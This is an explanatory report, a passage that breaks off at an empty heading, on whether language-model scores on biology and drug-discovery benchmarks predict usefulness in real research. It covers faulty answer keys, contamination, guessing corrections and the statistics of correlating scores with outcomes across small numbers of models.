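# Do language-model scores on biology and drug-discovery benchmarks predict usefulness in real research?

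## What the scores are taken to show

Benchmarks in biology and drug discovery are fixed sets of tasks, each with its own scoring rule, that developers and outside researchers use to compare language models. A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train the large ones behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict the next word across large collections of text, as Kearns explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). An agent is a language model that works in steps, running code and using tools on its own. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that the model or agent got right. Laboratories, drug companies and governments treat this score as a sign of what the model or agent could do in research, though it is unclear how far they should.

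### A quiz question and a research task

A knowledge benchmark consists of self-contained questions with one keyed answer each. A workflow benchmark copies pieces of real research work, with data files, tools or several steps. The difference is easiest to see on a single drug target. HMG-CoA reductase is an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol, and statins lower cholesterol by blocking it. An invented knowledge question about it might run:

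> Which compound does HMG-CoA reductase produce from its substrate? (A) squalene (B) mevalonate (C) acetoacetate (D) lanosterol

The answer is B. It is in any biochemistry textbook, and a program can mark it instantly. Here is an invented research task on the same enzyme:

> A team has 40 new compounds that block HMG-CoA reductase in a test tube. The spreadsheet gives each compound's potency, its uptake by liver cells and its toxicity to muscle cells. Repeat measurements disagree for eleven of the compounds. The budget pays for fresh batches of five compounds. Choose the five, and say which experiment should come first and what result should make the team abandon the series.

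Knowing about mevalonate barely helps with this task. The model has to spot the doubtful measurements, weigh potency against the risk of muscle damage, and decide what to spend money on. Two good chemists might choose different sets of five, and it would take months of lab work to find out who was right.

Even published findings can make poor answer keys. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes the case of metformin, a diabetes drug that works for some patients but not others. A 2011 paper reported a genetic variant that predicts who will respond. A year later, a second study tested the variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no effect. A meta-analysis of five cohorts then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported, so a benchmark's answer key would have been different after each study.

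Most benchmarks are more like the quiz question. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks across all subjects and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 36.9% used stand-ins such as exam-style science questions. Their sample stops at 2024, so it leaves out the more research-like tests released since.

### From a target to a medicine

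"Useful" means something different at each stage of drug discovery. The process usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity the drug will change (*Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*). The main question at this stage is whether changing that activity will help patients. Human genetics offers some guidance, but far from a guarantee. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimated that drug programmes with genetic evidence for their target were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to the market as programmes without it. They also found that, of 217 genes that genome-wide studies had tied to type 2 diabetes before 2020, only one became the target of a launched drug without also having stronger single-gene evidence.

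Once researchers have a target, they look for hits, which are compounds that bind to it and disturb its function. They run large collections of compounds through automated tests or search for candidates by computer. The useful measure of this step is the hit rate, the share of tested compounds that turn out to be active. According to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, hits typically act at micromolar concentrations and are not very selective, whereas the "lead" compounds that chemists develop from them act at nanomolar concentrations, roughly a thousand times lower. Chemists improve the compounds by making many variants and testing each for potency, selectivity, solubility, toxicity and the way the body absorbs and clears it. The useful measure of this work is time to candidate, which is how long the team needs to reach a compound fit for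 preclinical tests of safety and effect in cells and animals.

Then come trials in people. The US drug regulator describes them in FDA's *Step 3*:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dose and side effects | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: more safety data, in patients | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
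| 3: does it benefit patients? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | about 25–30% |

Multiplying the three shares leaves 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1. That agrees with the industry data in pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, which put the likelihood of approval at 6.7%, down from 10.4% in 2014. Drugs fail mainly for biological reasons. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of failures to lack of effect and a quarter to lack of safety. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) put the combined share at a similar 77%, using six decades of published data. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal testing, but the two papers' estimates support each other.

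A model could therefore be quite useful at one stage without changing the final result. If it doubles the hit rate against the wrong protein, the company reaches phase 2 somewhat sooner, but the trial still fails.

### What a driving test can and cannot predict

Psychologists call the real-world outcome that a test is used to predict the criterion. For a driving test, the criterion is safe driving, which researchers usually measure by crashes. For a biology benchmark, it might be finished experiments or well-chosen compounds. Predictive validity is how well the scores forecast the criterion.

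SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, reports that after the United Kingdom introduced a theory test on the rules of the road in 1997, new drivers' attitudes and behaviour improved somewhat but their crash risk did not fall. This is evidence about the effect of introducing a test, and it leaves open whether high scorers crash less than low scorers. That question is hard to study because people who fail are not allowed to drive alone, so researchers cannot count their crashes.

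A video test of how well drivers perceive hazards in traffic has done better. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that Queensland drivers with provisional licences who failed the test were 25% more likely to crash while driving during the next year, after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 48%, so the link is probably real but its size is uncertain.

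Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. A driving theory test may be a good measure of rule knowledge without being a measure of driving ability. Realism, which psychologists call ecological validity, is how closely the test resembles the activity itself. Video of moving traffic is more realistic than a printed question, and a drive on a public road with an examiner is more realistic still. But a realistic test does not necessarily predict later performance. SWOV reports that British researchers found no difference in crashes over the first six months between candidates who passed the practical test without a fault and those who passed with minor faults. However, the comparison included only people who had passed, which left little room for a difference to show.

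Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with their usual resources alone. A model's own benchmark score does not show this, just as a driving instructor's theory score does not show whether pupils drive better than they would have with a handbook and some practice.

### Who relies on the scores

When developers launch a model, they cite gains of a few points on a benchmark as evidence that it will be more useful to researchers. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* presented Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a better research partner and cited its score of 0.83 on a test on laboratory protocols, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor and 0.79 for humans. OpenAI made a similar case in April 2026 for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. It scored 0.751 on a bioinformatics test, compared with 0.732 for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI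 launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

Developers also use test results to judge how dangerous a model might be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025. The models' performance on scientific knowledge had improved, and the companies could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

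Drug companies and academic laboratories have to choose among AI tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* lists Amgen and Moderna among the model's launch partners. The bioinformatician Julio Saez-Rodriguez, interviewed by Allueva y Álava (2026) in *Benchmarking*, argues that rigorous benchmarks let scientists choose AI tools with confidence, provided that a method's developer does not also write the test and judge the result. Genentech and Roche released their own set of 100 computational biology tasks in spring 2026, which suggests that they did not find the existing public tests sufficient.

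Governments want to know which models could be misused, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict either usefulness or risk and often seem to overstate usefulness. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's site for AI policy, describes a growing consensus among governments and experts that this gap must be closed. Both discuss AI in general, so they give a reason to check the biology scores but don't estimate how far off those scores are. A company that trusts an inflated score loses money, while a government that does so may restrict a harmless model. If the tests miss a practical skill, a government may also allow the release of a dangerous one.

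### Three questions that look like one

People who ask whether benchmarks "work" may be asking whether a higher-scoring model is more useful. This question about ranking is the one that matters to a laboratory choosing between two products.

They may instead be asking whether a high score means that a model is useful, which a perfect ranking does not show. Suppose that five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on a chemistry quiz. Each then picks 100 compounds, of which 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively prove active. The quiz ranks the models correctly, but if 100 compounds drawn at random would also contain 5 active ones, even the best model does no better than chance and is of no use to the chemists. Conversely, several models may all be useful although their scores do not distinguish between them.

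People most often neglect to ask whether a biology score predicts anything beyond what general ability already predicts. Large, recent models tend to be better at most things, including biology quizzes and research tasks, so performance on both can rise together even if biological knowledge contributes nothing. A mathematics test might then predict success in the laboratory just as well. Kearns found a similar pattern on a public leaderboard of general reasoning tasks, where standard statistical models extracted one dominant factor that appeared to be little more than model size.

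Checking whether a benchmark measures a distinct ability requires control tests on unrelated subjects. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, testing 23 models on commonsense benchmarks, three control benchmarks on other abilities, and eight practical tasks that call for common sense. The commonsense scores predicted performance consistently across model families on only a narrow subset of the eight tasks. Biology may turn out differently, but a benchmark that claims to measure ability specific to biology has to pass the same kind of check.

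### From a score to a drug

Anyone who takes a quiz score as a sign of better medicines relies on a sequence of six results, each of which can fail on its own.

1. Question score: the model answers short questions and a program marks them.
2. Project result: the model works on a piece of actual research, such as choosing among compounds that chemists have already tested. Knowledge may not be what limits success there.
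3. Experimental judgement: the model says which experiment is worth running, or how it will turn out, before it has seen the result.
4. Full workflow: the model carries a project from the reading to the conclusions, over days or weeks. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2025), in *From Task Executors to Research Partners*, reviewed 14 benchmarks for preclinical research and found that every one tested isolated components. They imagine a postdoc who explores heart data on Monday, refines a hypothesis on Tuesday and learns of a budget cut on Thursday. None of the 14 would reveal whether the system still had Tuesday's hypothesis in view when it planned Thursday's experiments. Their search ended in October 2025.
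5. Person using the model: scientists or novices get further with it than without it. A capable model can fail here if people ask it the wrong things or cannot tell its good advice from its bad.
6. Drug outcome: better targets, faster candidates and, in the end, more drugs that succeed in trials. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and ChatGPT dates from late 2022, so a project that began with a chatbot's suggestion would not normally have reached approval yet.

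## How a knowledge score is produced and what distorts it

Experts or students write the questions for a knowledge benchmark and decide the correct answers. One program gives the model the questions, another grades its answers, and the developer publishes the average score. Each step can raise or lower the score without any change in the model's knowledge.

### The main tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, including college biology, medical genetics and virology. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that students collected the questions from free online sources. GPQA's questions are meant to be harder and impossible to answer by searching the web. They were written by people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry. Other specialists in the same field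 scored 65%, and skilled non-specialists with web access scored 34%. Developers usually quote scores on GPQA's "Diamond" subset of 198 questions, only 19 of which are on biology.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, roughly a tenth of them on biology and medicine. PubMedQA tests reading. The model gets a medical abstract without its conclusion and answers the paper's research question with yes, no or maybe. ChemBench has more than 2,700 chemistry questions. In the 2025 ChemBench paper, the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study, but they also failed some basic tasks and were overconfident.

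Two tests are closer to laboratory work. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, contains more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). Its questions cover skills such as reading figures, planning DNA cloning and finding errors in protocols. FutureHouse has since released a successor, LABBench2, built around research tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong.

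The table compares expert and model scores. The 2026 scores are from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers only open-weight models (models anyone can download). The leading closed models may well score higher. The GPT-4 score is from Dorm and Vesterbacka's *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026).

| Test | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
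| MMLU, college biology | about 90% (estimate for all subjects) | 95.1% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| PubMedQA | 78% | about 82% (2023) |
| LAB-Bench, protocol questions | 79% | 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% (on the full GPQA) | 87–93.5% (eight models, 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | no baseline | 26.7–46.9% (eight models, 2026) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only part | 21.1% | up to 56.4% (13 models, 2026) |

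For tests in the same format as the virology test, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio also matches questions to each expert's field on some of its tests. These conditions are not harsh, so the models' lead over the experts is probably real, though the tests measure only how well the models answer questions.

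### How a question becomes a percentage

Here is an invented question in the format of the virology test:

> A PCR, a reaction that copies a chosen stretch of DNA, yields no product. Which of these could explain it? (A) The annealing temperature was too high. (B) The mix lacked polymerase, the enzyme that copies the DNA. (C) The sample contained a substance that blocks the enzyme. (D) The machine ran five extra cycles.

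The questions have four to ten statements each, and Reflection AI gives credit only when the model picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. If A, B and C are correct, a model that picks only A and B gets zero, the same as a model that picks only D.

This rule makes lucky guesses rare, but it also widens the gaps between scores. Suppose every question has six statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 77% of statements correctly would get 21% of questions right (0.77 to the sixth power), and one that judges 91% correctly would get 57%. These scores are close to those of the experts and the best open model in the table, respectively. A score more than twice that of the experts may therefore reflect a much smaller gap in knowledge, though the real numbers depend on how errors cluster.

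How a tester prompts the model affects the score too. Reflection AI also compared base models, which have not had the final training that turns them into assistants. It tested its own model on GPQA Diamond without worked examples and reported 72.4%. The three rival models got five worked examples each and scored between 41.9% and 66.7%, and two of those figures came from the rivals' own reports. These differences may explain part of the gap.

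A program then has to find the answer in the reply. The software that Reflection AI used gave models an answer template that contained a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the program treated clear answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it. Humanity's Last Exam uses a second language model to compare each reply with the answer key. This handles different wordings better, but the second model can also make mistakes.

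An average score can hide how well a model does in biology. Nine-tenths of the questions in GPQA Diamond are on physics and chemistry, so a model could get every biology question wrong and still score 90%.

### Guessing

A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction assumes that the model knows a share K of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. With k options per question, its score p is then

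p = K + (1 − K)/k

and solving for K gives

K = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 55% on four-option questions into (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%. On GPQA, the same correction lowers the non-specialists' score from 34% to 12% and the specialists' from 65% to 53%.

If all models answer every question and every question has the same number of options, correcting for guessing does not change the models' ranking. The correction matters when judging how much a model knows or comparing tests with different formats. It is approximate, because a model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two, and the formula counts some of that partial knowledge as luck and some as full knowledge.

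The number of options can also be a poor guide to what a model with no relevant knowledge would score. PubMedQA has three possible answers, but a program that always answered "yes" would score about 55%, well above the 33% expected from random guessing. When a test lets models decline to answer, as LAB-Bench does, a model that declines when uncertain may score lower than one that guesses, although a scientist might prefer the one that declines.

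### Ceilings and small tests

Once most models score above 90% on a test, their scores are nearly the same. GPT-4 had reached 95.1% on MMLU's college biology questions by 2023. Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that a score that high can rise by only a few points, about as much as one model's score varies from run to run. They wanted to show that their company's literature search improves answers, and they could not do so with such a test.

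GPQA Diamond is close to the same state. The eight models in Reflection AI's comparison span 6.5 percentage points, or about 13 questions. With 198 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction, just from the choice of questions, so a laboratory choosing between models at 91% and 92.6% learns almost nothing from these scores. A question-by-question comparison could separate the models somewhat better, because they all answered the same questions, but the published averages don't allow one.

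Harder tests make models' scores differ again for a while. The best models scored under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it was released in January 2025, and less than two years later the best open model in the table scored 46.9%.

Small tests have a similar problem even when scores are far from the ceiling. Reflection AI ran 13 models on three SecureBio tests, using the same marking rule for each. Kimi K3 came first on molecular biology with 59.3%, GLM-5.2 on virology with 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own Beam, which was eighth on molecular biology, on human pathogens with 61%. These differences in ranking may reflect chance rather than each model's speciality. The virology part has 107 questions and the pathogen test has 100, so the margin of error is nearly 10 points each way, and the top five models on the pathogen test were within one point of each other.

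### Wrong answer keys

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The rate was 57% in virology, where about a third of the questions checked had a wrong answer key and others were unclear or had several correct answers. Many of the questions with wrong keys were simple, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors were introduced when the questions were copied from a textbook.

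Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on virology with the original answer keys, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Taken at face value, the original scores made these models look mediocre at virology.

The models' ranking also changed, which Gema and colleagues treat as a serious problem. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth of the ten on the original questions to a tie for first on the sound ones. But the new ranking is hardly more trustworthy than the old one, because only about 43 sound questions were left and the gap between the lowest score (86%) and the highest (93%) amounts to three questions.

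The filter used to build Humanity's Last Exam is a different source of error. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and good models will nearly always fail a question whose answer key is wrong. For example, if contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones. The share of bad questions then rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers were supposed to catch bad questions, but they did not have to fully check an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

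In 2025 FutureHouse used human reviewers and its own AI tools to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which decayed almost at once, and it is probably not a gas. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

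The organisers, Phan and colleagues, replied with their own estimates that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, so much of the dispute seems to be about how much disagreement makes an answer wrong. Even the organisers' lower figure is higher than the estimated error rate for MMLU as a whole. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in physics, where 16 of 99 questions checked closely had keys that were incorrect or physically impossible.

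In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs concerned only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so the nearly three-quarters of questions that were not accepted unchanged did not all have wrong answer keys. But in one chemistry question the molecular masses did not add up, so no answer could have been right.

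With the repaired questions, the scores of seven models rose by about 8 to 12 points. On text questions where the problem or the answer had changed, they rose by 30 to 40 points. Yet the order of the models on the full test stayed the same, apart from a tie between two of them that the repairs broke:

| Model | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
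| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Wrong answer keys therefore distort estimates of how good a model is more than they distort comparisons between models, at least when the models' scores are far apart. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the procedure may still have favoured answers that models tend to give.

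### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling the answer, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem. Public tests are especially prone to contamination because people copy and discuss them online. Dorm and Vesterbacka note that the older biomedical questions have been public for years and are plausibly in the training data of current models.

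It is hard to prove that a model has memorised a test, since most developers don't publish their training data. A high score on questions whose answer key is wrong can be a clue, because a model that reasons well should miss them, while one that has memorised the test may repeat the key's error. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on the others, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason. In virology the models did much worse on the faulty questions, which does not point to memorisation.

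Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite a school mathematics test on which models did significantly worse with new questions, and they take this as likely evidence of contamination. They also warn that developers can overfit to a test without training on its questions. If a company keeps the training methods that raise its score on one test, the model gradually becomes specialised in that test.

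Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes precautions against this for a set of virology questions. OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a program to flag signs of cheating and checked the flagged cases by hand.

Contamination is unlikely to explain all the progress, however. The virology questions in OpenAI's test had never been public, and every model it tested still scored above the human average of 40%. (OpenAI used a different set of questions from the one in the table, so the two human averages are not comparable.)

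### Right answers without the evidence

A model can sometimes answer a question without using the skill that the question is meant to test. For example, a test of how well models read X-rays might show a chest X-ray and mention that the patient is a 68-year-old heavy smoker who has been losing weight. If the options are lung cancer, a broken rib and a collapsed lung, a model can pick the cancer without using the image, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can read X-rays. Testers can check for this by removing the image and asking again. Whatever the model then scores above chance comes from the text, the answer options or general knowledge.

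Dorm and Vesterbacka ran the equivalent check on SciFact, a set of 208 biomedical claims that a model has to mark as supported or refuted by the literature. Claude Sonnet 5 got 87.6% right without access to any literature, 93.1% with web search, and 94.4% with their company's search tool. The model could therefore do most of the test from memory, although SciFact is nominally a test of weighing published evidence. Because of this result, they later flagged questions in their own set for expert review if an answer written without any search covered at least half of the required points.

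Multiple-choice options can give help that a scientist at the bench would not have. LAB-Bench's protocol questions describe a flawed procedure and its failed result, and the model has to choose the fix. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so that the model had to come up with the fix itself. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience took this version. Their median score was 42% and their consensus answers scored 54%, while humans scored 79% on the multiple-choice version. The people and the exact questions differed, so the format may not account for the whole drop.

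All the models in OpenAI's test scored below the experts' median. Two months later, Anthropic advertised a model that beat humans on the multiple-choice version. The two companies tested different models, but a reader who saw only one announcement would have thought the matter more settled than it was.

### How common these weaknesses are

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, and their results give some idea of how often test makers guard against such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that did not present a suitable benchmark. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

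| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions counted in the 78.2% were contested. The low rate of statistical testing may do the most harm in practice, because a margin of error is easy to calculate and would have shown that many of the small leads described above mean little.

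The figures are approximate, because two people independently reviewed only 46 of the papers and their agreement was moderate. The review also leaves out tests that companies published on their own and tests in specialist journals, where many biology and chemistry tests appear. It describes the field's general practices, and tests from biologists may be better or worse.

### What the tests are good for

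Knowledge tests remain popular because they are easy to grade, repeat and audit. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, whereas free-form answers need experts or a second model to grade them. Reflection AI put 13 models through the same questions three times each under nearly identical conditions, which would be impractical with laboratory work that takes months. Publishing a fixed set of questions also lets outsiders find its faults, as FutureHouse did. Keeping the questions secret protects against contamination but makes such audits harder.

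These tests also help expose missing knowledge. A model that cannot pick the reason a PCR failed from a list of options is unlikely to fix a failed PCR in the lab, so a very low score is a reason for caution, provided that the answer key is correct and the marking works. A high score is weaker evidence of usefulness. Reflection AI says that its virology results do not show whether a model can carry out laboratory work or improve a user's experiments. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from battery research, where a model may predict a material's conductivity well but still be unable to take a candidate through synthesis and measurement.

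It is less clear whether a model needs to memorise the knowledge. A model with a good search tool can look up a fact, as the SciFact results show, but it has to know enough to search for the right thing and recognise a bad answer. For now, people who need to compare models quickly often have little besides knowledge scores to use, and the organisers of one controlled trial used such scores to choose which models to give participants.

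## How to test whether a score predicts usefulness

To test whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness, researchers need to score several language models on the benchmark and separately measure how useful each one is in real research. The correlation between the two measurements shows how well the score predicts usefulness. Drug researchers check laboratory models of disease in much the same way, by comparing results in cells or animals with results in patients.

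### The basic study

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a chemistry quiz predicts how well models choose compounds. It could run this study:

1. Choose the models, preferably from several developers, before looking at any results.
2. Give every model the same quiz under the same conditions.
3. Have each model pick 100 compounds from the same library. Test them all in the same way, without telling the technicians which model picked what.
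4. Calculate the correlation between the quiz scores and the numbers of active compounds.

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the models lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0, there is no linear relationship between score and the number of active compounds. The rank correlation, ρ, is the same calculation applied to the models' ranks on the two measures. It suits a buyer who only wants to know which model is better.

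*RehearsalBench* (2026) tested this for business decisions by ranking 12 models twice, first on a benchmark about the effects of changing a company and then on changes that real companies had made. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the same five models led both rankings. Without the two changes at US banks, the correlation fell to 0.73. The link is probably real, but those two cases made it look considerably stronger. A biology version would compare models' scores on benchmark questions with their results on research projects.

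### The sample size is the number of models

Testing eight models on a 10,000-question quiz measures each model's knowledge very precisely, but the correlation between score and usefulness still has only eight data points. Finding out whether the pattern holds generally requires testing more models.

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Because r cannot go above 1, chance errors around a high correlation are lopsided. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly symmetrical:

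z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Converting the two ends back to correlations gives the interval for r.

With eight models and an observed correlation of 0.5, Fisher's z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% confidence interval for z runs from −0.327 to 1.426, which converts to correlations from −0.32 to 0.89. The quiz could therefore be an excellent predictor of how well models choose compounds, or models with higher quiz scores could be somewhat worse at choosing them.

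With four models and a correlation of 0.8, Fisher's z is 1.099 and its standard error is 1. The 95% interval for r runs from −0.70 to 0.996, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or almost perfect. Even a perfect match between two rankings of four models is weak evidence, because a random ranking would match 1 time in 24.

| Models | Observed correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
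| 4 | 0.8 | −0.70 to 0.996 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Studies this small are common. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) tested how well eight models judge their own answers and compared the results with their MMLU scores. It found a rank correlation of 0.643, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93, and rightly did not claim that its test predicts outside results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report a correlation of 0.87 across six models between two tests of abstract visual reasoning. Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.99.

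The true uncertainty is often even larger, because the formula assumes that the models are independent. Versions from one developer share much of their training and tend to succeed and fail together, so ten models from two developers may provide little more evidence than two models would.

### Noisy measurements

A test's scores can correlate weakly with real performance because the test is a poor predictor or because either measurement is noisy. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance. That result could have either cause, or both.

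Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between models and not from chance. It limits the correlation that a study can observe:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

A realistic reliability for the score is 0.789, which *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) estimated for general ability scores from a public leaderboard.

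Laboratory outcomes can be much noisier than quiz scores. Suppose five models have true hit rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, and each picks 100 compounds. The middle model will find three active compounds on average, but chance will typically move that number up or down by one or two. Chance would cause more than half of the variation among the five models' results, which leaves a reliability of about 0.41. The quiz's reliability is 0.789, so even if it ranked the models' true skill perfectly, the study would on average find a correlation of only about √(0.789 × 0.41), or 0.57. With 500 compounds per model, the reliability of the laboratory results and the expected correlation would both rise to about 0.78.

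Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. This correction widens the interval by the same factor, so it cannot make up for having too few models in the study.

Noise can also hide agreement between tests of the same thing. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared how eight tests of social bias ranked nine models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full), which is no better than chance. According to the paper, this result is expected given the tests' low reliability, and nine models are enough to rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

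### Comparing only the best models

A test can rank models well overall and still be a poor guide to the best few. Suppose a quiz ranks ten models from 1 to 10, and the laboratory ranking is the same except that the first and second models swap places, the third and fourth swap, and so on. The rank correlation is 0.94 across all ten models, 0.6 among the top four, and −1 among the top two. Every model is off by one place, but an error of that size lowers the correlation more when fewer models are ranked.

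Benchmark scores usually correlate more weakly with other measures when the models compared are similar in ability. Statisticians call this range restriction. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that within a narrow band of ability, raw scores on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with the models' estimated capability. The paper also examined five benchmarks question by question and found that each gave the least information about the models at the top of its range.

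Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how strongly models' scores on four benchmarks correlated with each other. The average correlation was 0.90 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised. The correlation could also have dropped because the later models' scores span a narrower range, or by chance, since the second figure is based on only four models.

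The range of models a study should cover depends on the decision it will inform. A laboratory choosing between this month's three leading models needs to know how well the score separates those three, which a high correlation across five years of models does not show. The wider comparison is more useful to a government deciding which of several hundred models deserve closer testing.

### Newer models are better at everything

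A wide range of models creates the opposite problem. Here are invented results for six models released over three years:

| Year | Model | Quiz score | Active compounds out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | B | 44% | 1 |
| 2 | C | 60% | 4 |
| 2 | D | 64% | 3 |
| 3 | E | 80% | 6 |
| 3 | F | 84% | 5 |

The correlation between quiz score and the number of active compounds found is 0.91, but only because both rose over time. The models' release dates would have predicted the results just as well. In each of the three years, the model with the higher quiz score found fewer active compounds, so a chemist who chose that year's model by quiz score would have chosen the wrong one.

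Real benchmarks show a strong time trend. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks, with the highest figure for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

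One remedy is to compare only models released within a few months of each other. Another is to subtract the score expected from a model's release date and correlate the remainder with usefulness. The second method can remove too much, because newer models are more capable, and part of that improvement may be the skill that the test measures.

### What many benchmarks have in common

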